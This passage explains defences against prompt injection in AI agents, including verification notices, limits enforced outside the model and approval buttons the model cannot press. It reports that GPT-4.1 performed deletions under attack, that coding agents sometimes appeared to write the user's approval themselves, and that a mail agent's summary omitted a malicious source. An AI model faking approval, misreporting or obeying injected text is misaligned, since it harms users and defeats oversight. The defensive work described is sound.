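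In a separate test on 37 models, Leong replaced unsigned content in prewritten conversations with a notice that verification had failed. This lowered the average attack success rate from 45.2% to 2.5%. In the attacks that still worked, the remaining text looked harmless but was enough to prompt the action. The test collected 41,455 replies but used only 44 distinct prompts, so it covers a narrow range of attacks.

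Leong argues that limits that must always hold should be enforced outside the model. The test results support this better for the folder limit than for the broader question of what the user wants. They also give a reason not to rely on a model's past good behavior. Under the same test conditions, GPT-4.1 carried out a deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 1 of 126 on another.

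*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out further limits. The software has to label sources correctly, which it may not do if an attack has compromised it too. Checking actions one at a time can miss a series of permitted actions that together cause harm. The software may also have no standard way to verify what another organisation's agent is allowed to request.

### Approval that the model cannot write

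Some actions fall within an agent's permissions but still depend on what the user wants, so the software can ask the user directly. The user should answer with a button in the application rather than text in the conversation, where an attacker can imitate the user's approval and coding agents have sometimes appeared to write it themselves. The button is safer only if the agent can't press it and the software checks that it was pressed before running the tool.

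*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval request that only asks whether the agent may "continue" hides the decision from the user. The software should take the details from the tool call itself, since the model's description of the action may repeat the attacker's version. It should also ask rarely, because people who see many requests start to approve them by reflex. A short list of allowed tools for each task can let most routine actions run without a request.

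For the passport, the software could show the user the file's name, the address that would receive it, and a note that the address came from an unknown sender's email. The mail agent's summary had left out that source.
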